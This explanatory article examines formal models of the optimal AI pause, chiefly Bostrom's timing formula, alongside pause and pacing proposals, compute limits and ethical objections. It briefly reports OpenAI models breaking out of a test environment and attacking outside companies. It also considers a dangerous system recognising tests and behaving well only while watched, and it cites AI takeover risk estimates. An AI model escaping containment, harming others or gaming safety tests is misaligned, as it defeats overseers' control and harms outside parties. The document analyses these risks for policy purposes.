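# Can formal models of the best AI development pause guide real policy?

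## What is a model of the best AI pause, and why does it matter now?

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to developing or deploying more capable AI systems. People who ask for one usually fear that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. An optimal-pause model is a mathematical model that finds the timing or length of a pause that scores best on a stated objective, such as how many more years people now alive can expect to live. The user enters how likely a launch today would be to end in catastrophe, how fast safety research lowers that chance, and how fast people die of other causes in the meantime, and the model calculates how long to wait.

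In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculated many such waiting times. If launching superintelligence today carries a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best wait in Bostrom's basic version is 9.4 years. If the chance today is 5% instead, the best course is to launch as soon as possible. Both answers are for an idealised world in which somebody simply picks the date. Companies and governments have begun to make real decisions about slowing AI down, so it matters what one would have to add to a model's answer to turn it into advice.

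### Calls for a pause since 2023

The first widely noticed demand for a pause was an open letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

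No such pause followed. When the six months ran out in September, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute pointed to other results: a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that researchers would have had little to learn from 2023 models, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter, but a formal model can represent his argument. The argument concerns safety productivity, which is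 how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. If productivity is low now and will be high later, a month of pause is worth more later.

In 2025 the demands grew much larger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The draft treaty published with the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would forbid every member state to develop superintelligence "by any means". Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, so their ban can be compared with a six-month pause as a much longer version of it. The Future of Life Institute's statement of autumn 2025 replaced the fixed term with two conditions. Its signatories, more than 50,000 according to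 the AI Safety Newsletter, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

In 2026 "pacing" became the dominant term for using rules to slow the development of frontier AI (the few most capable models), with a full pause as the extreme case. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offered it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, and staff at several leading laboratories asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down.

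Amodei followed in September with a call to slow the rate at which models improve. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He did not mean that training should halt. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others use "pacing" more broadly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August, lists a temporary full pause as the simplest of four ways to pace, so two people who both favour pacing may disagree about whether anyone should ever stop.

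### What would stop, and who would stop it

Most proposals start with training, the computation that produces a model, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and outsiders may be able to detect it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the institute that wrote the letter, suggests that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, without affecting other AI research or systems already on the market.

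A far more detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that make up training. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. By estimates cited in the paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the limit is lower than the amount used to train some existing models, though those could stay in service.

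Under a limit on computation alone, AI could keep getting more capable, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project focuses more narrowly on the use of AI to do AI research. Its best guess at a rule is that companies may use a model for this purpose only if it finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Companies could keep training new models, but they would have to wait before using each generation to help build the next.

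A pause can also stop deployment. Bostrom's more elaborate models favour a short pause after a sufficiently capable system exists but before its developer rolls it out at scale, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. The US government has already held back models in this way, though for other reasons. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a third. But a hold on release doesn't affect models that a company uses only internally. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out of the test environment was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

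A single company can pause on its own. After the July incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive when the company is ahead of its rivals. It needs no regulator, and it ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current leader's advantage at a few months. Anthropic said in a 2026 report, summarised by Fudan University, that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than several pausing together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for joint pauses, would tie them to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they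 detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

A government can make every company on its territory pause for longer than any of them would choose, but it cannot do the same to companies abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough estimates from people who want a global halt, and they cover only the time others need to reach the present frontier, which may still be some way from superintelligence. An agreement among all the relevant states would not have this time limit, but its members would need some way to check on one another.

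### What waiting costs and what it buys

Bostrom's argument for counting the harm of delay starts with the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the comparison some critics of AI development make with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe. The patient may die in surgery, but without it faces a small daily risk of death that adds up and grows. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon can make sense, as long as the disease does not kill the patient first.

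The daily figure is equivalent to about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly three-quarters of one per cent of everyone alive. If we count only lives, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. This calculation favours moving quickly because it assumes that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. But it leaves out other possible harms of waiting, such as longer exposure to war or engineered disease that a well-behaved superintelligence could have helped to prevent. Even so, it shows that people disagree about how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk. Someone who expects a reduction of ten percentage points should want the pause, while someone who expects almost none should not, even if they think the risk is high.

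Scher and colleagues don't see the decision as this kind of trade. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that societies impose strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching increases the life expectancy of people now alive at any risk below 97%. The two positions differ partly because they compare different alternatives. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades, and don't consider giving it up forever. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions that the models represent with a few terms.

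### The terms of the calculation

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Bostrom assumes that everyone alive today has a hazard rate of death of 1 in 40 per year, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average, and that successful superintelligence would lower it to 1 in 1,400. Holding the rate constant keeps the mathematics simple, but it overstates the harm of waiting in the early years, because a rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, roughly three times the real number.

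The catastrophe probability is the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, depending on the model. Bostrom means extinction and treats it as a single gamble at launch, like the operation. The AI Futures Project means an irreversible AI takeover and spreads the risk over time, as a hazard rate that accumulates into a probability. In an example whose numbers it admits are uncertain, it supposes that AI development at full speed would bring a 75% chance of takeover and that regulation could lower this to around 40%. It estimates that, with three leading companies, the lower figure allows each a hazard rate of roughly 1% a month. Together, the three would add about 3% a month, which accumulates to 40% in about seventeen months.

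The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model gives less weight to later benefits. At 3%, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life today. In Bostrom's basic model, discounting favors a later launch, even though it is a form of impatience. The main benefit of a successful launch is centuries of extra life, and discounting reduces the weight of those distant centuries much more than it reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. If the probability of catastrophe is 50% and safety research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best course is to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years with a 3% discount rate.

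The best pause also depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so extinction in 2030 would be a loss to some eight billion people. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist later, so the loss would include everyone who might have lived afterwards. On the impersonal view, a small reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a long delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce that risk. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view throughout. In a note above the online version, he explains that he originally planned to include an impersonal analysis but left it out to keep the text from getting too long, and that it may never get done.

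### Why a waiting time is not yet advice

Bostrom writes that he has been asking about the best date "as if the world had a knob for different dates". In practice, nobody can simply set the date, because different actors want different things, the ideal date may be out of reach, and trying to get closer to it may itself do harm. He therefore concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

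The 9.4-year pause in the first example shows how much this matters. No company could wait that long on a lead of a few months. If the United States paused alone, and Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, the frontier would stop advancing for half a year, until a Chinese company began to push it forward. The two countries together might manage a couple of years. To use the 9.4-year figure, a government would need to know who else would pause, how to verify that they had, and how ending the pause eight or nine years early would affect the risk.

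## How does a model work out how long to wait?

The 9.4-year wait comes from a formula short enough to work through by hand. Bostrom builds up to it in the paper he circulated in February 2026. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, then lets the launch date vary, and then adds complications one at a time so that readers can see how much each assumption changes the answer.

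### Now or never

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would produce medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

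Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching today then gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching comes out ahead when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold is this high because the lives people could gain are so long. If superintelligence had no effect on ageing and added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. In a reply to a reader, Bostrom warned that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this test. The test compares only average years of life, so a 3% chance of 1,400 years counts as better than a certain 40. It also omits the option that matters for a pause, launching later at a lower risk.

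### The timing formula

Finding the best date takes five quantities:

- p₀ is the catastrophe probability today, meaning the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone.
- g is yearly safety progress, the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two.
- r is the same progress written as a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a g of 10%, r is about 0.105.
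- m₀ is the hazard rate of death before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025 a year.
- m₁ is the hazard rate of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007 a year.

After t years of research the catastrophe probability has fallen to p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>. The average number of years that people now alive can expect, if the launch happens at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁.

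The first part is the number of years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best t, consider what happens if everyone waits slightly longer. Write p for the catastrophe probability at that moment. Research removes risk at a rate of r × p, and each bit of risk removed is a chance of 1,400 years that people would otherwise have lost. Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀, and with probability 1 − p they would have gained those 1,400 years from a launch today, so waiting costs m₀ × (1 − p). People also get to live through the waiting time itself. A year of that is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, which is m₁. Waiting therefore pays as long as

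r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Rearranging this gives a threshold. Waiting pays while p is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and stops paying once p falls below it. Since the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at rate r, the time it takes to reach the threshold is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below the threshold, so it is best to launch immediately.

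If the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk initially falls at a rate of about 5.3 percentage points a year, while the net loss from waiting is about 1.2 points. At first, waiting is clearly worth it. The advantage then shrinks because removing a tenth of a smaller risk gains less, and because each death during the wait is a greater loss when a launch is more likely to succeed. The gain and loss become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

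Launching on the best date in this example still carries nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. At the model's hazard rate, about a fifth of the people alive at the start would also have died of other causes by then. Waiting until then raises the chance that any given person survives to enjoy a successful launch from 50% to 64%, and average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

The formula gives an exact date, but launching several years earlier or later makes little difference to life expectancy. A launch after 5 years or after 15 years gives a life expectancy of about 875 years, within 4% of the best. But the probability of catastrophe would be 30% at the earlier date and 10% at the later one. The two dates are almost equally good by the measure Bostrom uses, so anyone who gives even a little extra weight to humanity's survival would choose the later one.

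### Slow progress and fast progress

With the starting risk still at 50%, different rates of safety progress give these waits:

| Yearly safety progress (g) | Risk below which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If progress is 1% a year, a year of research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, less than half the reduction needed to offset the deaths that occur during that year. Waiting isn't worthwhile at all unless progress exceeds about 2.3% a year. At 90%, waiting is very worthwhile, but only for 1.7 years, because by then the risk is down to 1% and further research can reduce it little. For this starting risk, the longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when progress is 7% or 8% a year.

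A short wait can therefore have two very different reasons. With 90% progress, people launch soon because safety research has already removed most of the risk. With 1% progress, they launch at once, despite a 50% chance of extinction, because research is too slow to be worth waiting for. In this model, believing that safety research is going badly is usually a reason to launch sooner, whereas many people who hold that belief conclude that development should stop. The model supports their conclusion only when the starting risk is extreme. With no safety progress at all, never launching is best once the risk exceeds 97%, as in the now-or-never test.

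The waits grow long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow. At 1% progress a year, a starting risk of 80% justifies a wait of 14.3 years, and one of 95% justifies 31.4. (The table in Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 for both, a misprint that a reader spotted after programming the formula independently and reported under the online version.) The starting risk makes less difference when progress is faster. At 10% a year, research halves the risk every 6.6 years, so doubling the starting risk adds 6.6 years to the wait. Raising it from 50% to 99% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 15.9, and in both cases the launch happens once the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

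Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a larger one would have led to an immediate launch in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, but under the formula a larger figure barely changes the best wait. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the wait in the main example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life after the launch increases what people lose by dying beforehand, but it increases what they lose in a failed launch just as much. A shorter life makes more difference. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the best wait would be about 19.5 years.

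### An earlier model with a different hazard

The forerunner closest to this formula is a model that Binder published in 2021. In the summary that Bostrom gives, it weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that builds up in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate. In symbols, with h for the background hazard rate, that moment arrives when

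r × p/(1 − p) = h.

The left side is the rate at which the chance of a safe launch grows, as a fraction of its current size. If that chance is growing by 3% a year and the background hazard is 1%, another year of waiting is worthwhile. Bostrom's condition reduces to Binder's when the value of the years people live while waiting is negligible compared with the payoff from a safe launch.

Binder and Bostrom put different hazards into the equation. Binder uses the chance that some other threat, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another, malicious AI system, destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and the starting risk and progress are still 50% and 10%, the best course is to wait about 38 years, until the risk of a launch has fallen to roughly 1%. Bostrom uses the chance that an individual dies from any cause, which he sets 25 times higher, and the best wait drops to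 about nine years. The two calculations make the same assumptions about AI and safety research and differ only in whose interests they count.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

A discount rate, ρ, changes one term in the formula from m₀ + r to m₀ + ρ + r, which lowers the risk threshold and lengthens the wait. At a rate of 3%, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33 years and 40 years count as about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice an ordinary life, rather than 35 times as much, so people have less reason to take the risk. In the main example, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

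That calculation assumes that a year of life after the launch is worth the same as a year now. Bostrom hopes it would be worth more, and he represents this by giving later years a higher quality weight. If later life is twice as good, the effect of discounting reverses:

| Discount rate | Wait if later life is as good as now | Wait if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
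| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life after the launch is better as well as longer, part of the benefit begins on launch day rather than centuries later, so an impatient person has more reason to avoid delay. At a 3% discount rate, making later life ten times as good shortens the wait to 4.1 years, but even making it infinitely good would leave a wait of about 3.6 years. Some wait remains because people must be alive to enjoy the better life, and a failed launch would prevent that just as dying before the launch would.

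Caution, by contrast, lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. In the models so far that bet is fair, because a life of 1,400 years counts as 35 times as valuable as a life of 40. Bostrom corrects for this with a standard economic formula for diminishing returns, in which the value of x years is proportional to x<sup>1−γ</sup>. The larger γ is, the less each extra year adds. He sets γ at 0.26, a middle value from health economists' estimates, which are based on asking people how they trade off longer and shorter lives. At that value, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. With a 3% discount rate and later life twice as good, caution lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from about 25% to 21%. Across the range of estimates he uses, the wait varies from 7.7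 to 9.0 years.

With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the wait stays between roughly four and thirteen years under all of these adjustments. The adjustments matter much more when progress is slow. At 1% a year, a 3% discount rate turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait. If later life is also twice as good, immediate launch is best again, and adding caution makes the wait 4.4 years. Research at that speed takes 69 years to halve the risk, so a small change in the risk people will accept moves the launch date by decades. Anyone who expects safety research to be slow has to settle the questions about discounting and the quality of later life before the model is useful to them.

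### Why the best pause may come late

Bostrom's next model drops two unrealistic assumptions made so far, that anyone could launch superintelligence today and that research advances at a steady pace. It splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and deployment at scale. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though Bostrom does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

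Safety research moves at a moderate pace in Phase 1, when researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once the real system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which fades as researchers use up the easier problems. He works through eight versions with different numbers. In one of them, AGI is five years away, and a starting risk of 50% falls like this:

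| Period | Length | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 21% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| A slower period | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| Everything after that | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The first three and a half months of research on the real system remove as large a share of the risk as about three and a half years of earlier research. With a 3% discount rate, later life twice as good and middling caution, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. It ends when research slows again to removing 10% of the risk a year, which at a risk of 15% is too slow to justify more deaths during the wait. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and 4.9 years if it is 99%.

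If people could also shorten Phase 1, many versions of the model would favour doing so. In the version above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, pause for about four years and launch eleven months before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The only downside of hurrying that this calculation counts is the loss of safety research that people would have done in the time saved. It leaves out any danger from the hurry itself, such as developers skipping precautions.

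The case for a short, late pause depends on the burst of fast safety progress, which Bostrom assumes. He gives sensible reasons why progress should speed up and then slow down, and Amodei's complaint that researchers had little to learn from the models of 2023 also supports this pattern. But Bostrom offers no measurements to show that research would remove risk at 70% a year instead of 20%, or that the burst would last months instead of years.

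The best length of pause depends heavily on these numbers. If there is no burst and research continues at 10% a year after AGI arrives, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to about 3.4, because researchers need longer to bring the risk down. If research on the real system turns out to be very hard and progress drops to 1%, the best plan is to launch without a pause, at a risk of 30%. The printed results also follow the assumed timetable closely. Across the eight versions and seven starting risks, the best plan includes a pause in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years.

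Bostrom has answered the general complaint about invented numbers. He advises readers not to focus too much on the figures and says he means the formal models mostly to illustrate the patterns that different assumptions imply. That is a fair defence of the simple timing model, whose main pattern holds for a wide range of inputs. It is a weaker defence of the late pause, because the pattern there largely restates the assumed burst of progress. A policymaker who wants to rely on the late-pause result needs evidence that researchers learn much faster from a finished system than from its predecessors.

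### How fast people die while they wait

The other stipulated input is mortality. The constant hazard rate of 1 in 40 overstates deaths in the early years, so it makes waiting in those years look deadlier than it is. Replacing m₀ with the actual present rate, about 0.75%, raises the best wait in the basic example from 9.4 years to roughly 20. That overcorrects, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older. A model with realistic ageing would give an answer in between, so the constant rate, which keeps the formula simple, probably shortens the wait by several years.

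Bostrom also considers other reasons mortality could change. Systems just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and then more people would die during a long pause. Or medicine might improve without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long.

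In the version with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years if the death rate doubles when AGI arrives, and 6.1 years if it instead falls to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. The increase would be larger without the 3% discount rate, which counts against delay even when hardly anyone is dying, and without the assumption that safety research slows down after the burst.

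One reader pointed out that the paper calculates how better medicine would change the launch date but never estimates how likely better medicine is. The main tables in effect give it a probability of zero. This is a serious gap for people in their thirties or forties, who may live long enough to benefit from treatments not yet invented. In the basic formula, halving the death rate would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 15. Replying to a similar comment, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He said progress had been slow so far but did not estimate the chance of a breakthrough. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

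### Waiting for evidence instead of a date

All the calculations so far assume that people know the starting risk. If they don't, a fixed date is a poor plan because it ignores what they learn along the way. Bostrom's last model adds safety tests to the two-phase timetable. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the decision-maker at first considers them equally likely, so the average is 50%. Research lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, whatever its true level. Each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe.

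After each test result, the decision-maker updates the odds using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If AGI already exists, the first test comes after a little over two months, when research has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass makes low starting risks more plausible and lowers the average to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. Later tests can still reverse a shift this large.

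The calculation then works backwards from a distant final date to the present in steps of about 18 days. At each step, it compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more research and results, for every opinion the decision-maker might hold by then. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process, a series of choices about something whose true condition the chooser can't see directly. The solution is a rule for whether to launch or wait at each date, given the state of the evidence.

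Under such a rule, the length of the pause depends on the test results. In the version with AGI five years away, the average pause is 4.7 months if the true starting risk is 1%, 3.1 years if it is 50% and 5.6 years if it is 99%. The decision-maker never learns the true risk, but dangerous systems fail tests more often, so the pause tends to be longer for them.

Bostrom compares this with the best fixed pause for someone equally uncertain who has no tests. In the same version, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. But in a version where AGI exists from the start, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because safe systems are no longer subject to a delay meant for dangerous ones, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall gains from testing are small, at most 3.6% on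 the model's scale of value. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests he assumes, which are infrequent and so crude that they can identify a terrible system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

This model partly answers the objection about stipulated numbers, since people no longer need to know the starting risk. They still need to know how fast research reduces it, because the timetable of burst and slowdown is fixed in advance and the tests don't measure it. If research stalled, the decision-maker would still believe that the risk was falling on schedule.

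The rule also depends on more dangerous systems failing the tests more often. A dangerous system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass, and the rule would then bring its launch forward. Finally, as Bostrom notes, the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that had already announced a release date, or that had a rival a few weeks behind, might run every test and still launch on the day it had planned, whatever the results.

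## Whose interests decide the answer?

Two people can agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly research makes it safer, and still want launch dates decades apart. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait was 9.4 years to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive, but about 38 years to maximize humanity's chance of survival. The 38-year result was based on a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other threats. If natural disasters were the only other threat, the best wait for humanity's survival would be at least a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

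### Existing people and future people

Bostrom himself supplied a well-known argument for the longer waits. His 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* considers how many people could live if humanity eventually settled other star systems. Because such a civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

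People now alive cannot wait ten million years. At the hazard rate in the 2026 paper, about one in forty of them dies in each year of delay. The paper gives no value to people born in the meantime.

Many people care about both groups. We can include both in the timing formula by adding a term for humanity's survival to the years that existing people gain. The table below keeps the 50% starting risk and 10% progress. It gives the extra value of survival relative to the 1,400-year lives that everyone now alive would gain from a successful launch.

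| Extra value placed on humanity's survival | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| As much as the lives of everyone now alive | 17 years | 8.3% |
| Ten times as much | 39 years | 0.8% |
| A hundred times as much | 67 years | 0.04% |

This calculation ignores other threats to humanity and assumes that research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk throughout the wait, which is optimistic over several decades. Still, even a little concern for future people changes the answer. Someone who values everything that comes after us only as much as the lives of people now alive would wait nearly twice as long and accept less than half the risk.

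### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that if readers protest that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating where the person-affecting view leads. Häggström sees this as a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer benefits from a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one without that restriction to a future that may never arrive.

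The subtitle *Mundane Considerations for Existing People* states the paper's restriction openly. Objections to that restriction have more force against the paper's ending, where Bostrom offers hurrying to AGI and slowing down afterwards as a "possible practical upshot". Under an impersonal analysis, hurrying could easily turn out to sacrifice too much early safety research. In the discussion under the online version, Bostrom defended his choice by saying that governments and voters use an even narrower standard. He wrote that they usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia and care relatively little about foreigners alive today. That is a fair description of much policy, though many voters who never think about future millennia would still mind if humanity died out.

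Häggström also doubts that the model captures what existing people want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, though neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on the question. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Concern for people not yet born is not offset in this way, and his analysis leaves it out. Häggström would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, a requirement of democratic legitimacy that choosing a different objective for the model cannot replace.

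Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching gives a break-even risk of 97%, and a footnote explains that this figure can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Another objection comes from a reader of the online version, who pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The reader thought that people would overwhelmingly find the second option reprehensible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first option worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

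In reply to this reader, Bostrom warned against calling a 97% risk acceptable and pointed out that his later models include factors the first one ignores. He added that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For instance, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the timing formula gives a best date when the risk is still 32%. By the model's own measure, that is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

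Bostrom answers the charge that he endorses a 97% risk. But averaging life expectancy over the people now alive still makes a one-in-three chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of a third of humanity. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse needs a different objective, such as one with an added term for survival.

### Old, sick and poor people

The best date also differs among people now alive. The timing formula uses an average of 40 remaining years of life, but we can run it for people with more or fewer years left, again with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

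| Remaining life without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 years | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 years | 12.7 years | 13% |

Someone with ten years to live would do best to accept nearly even odds, while someone with sixty should wait for much better ones. Bostrom concludes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they may die before a safer one is possible. Poor and unhappy people also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

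Policy analysts often give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because the worse off are largely the people who benefit from speed. He holds this view despite the possible objection that poor countries have young populations, and young people can wait longer. He points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and he still finds a gap, though a smaller one, when he compares average remaining years.

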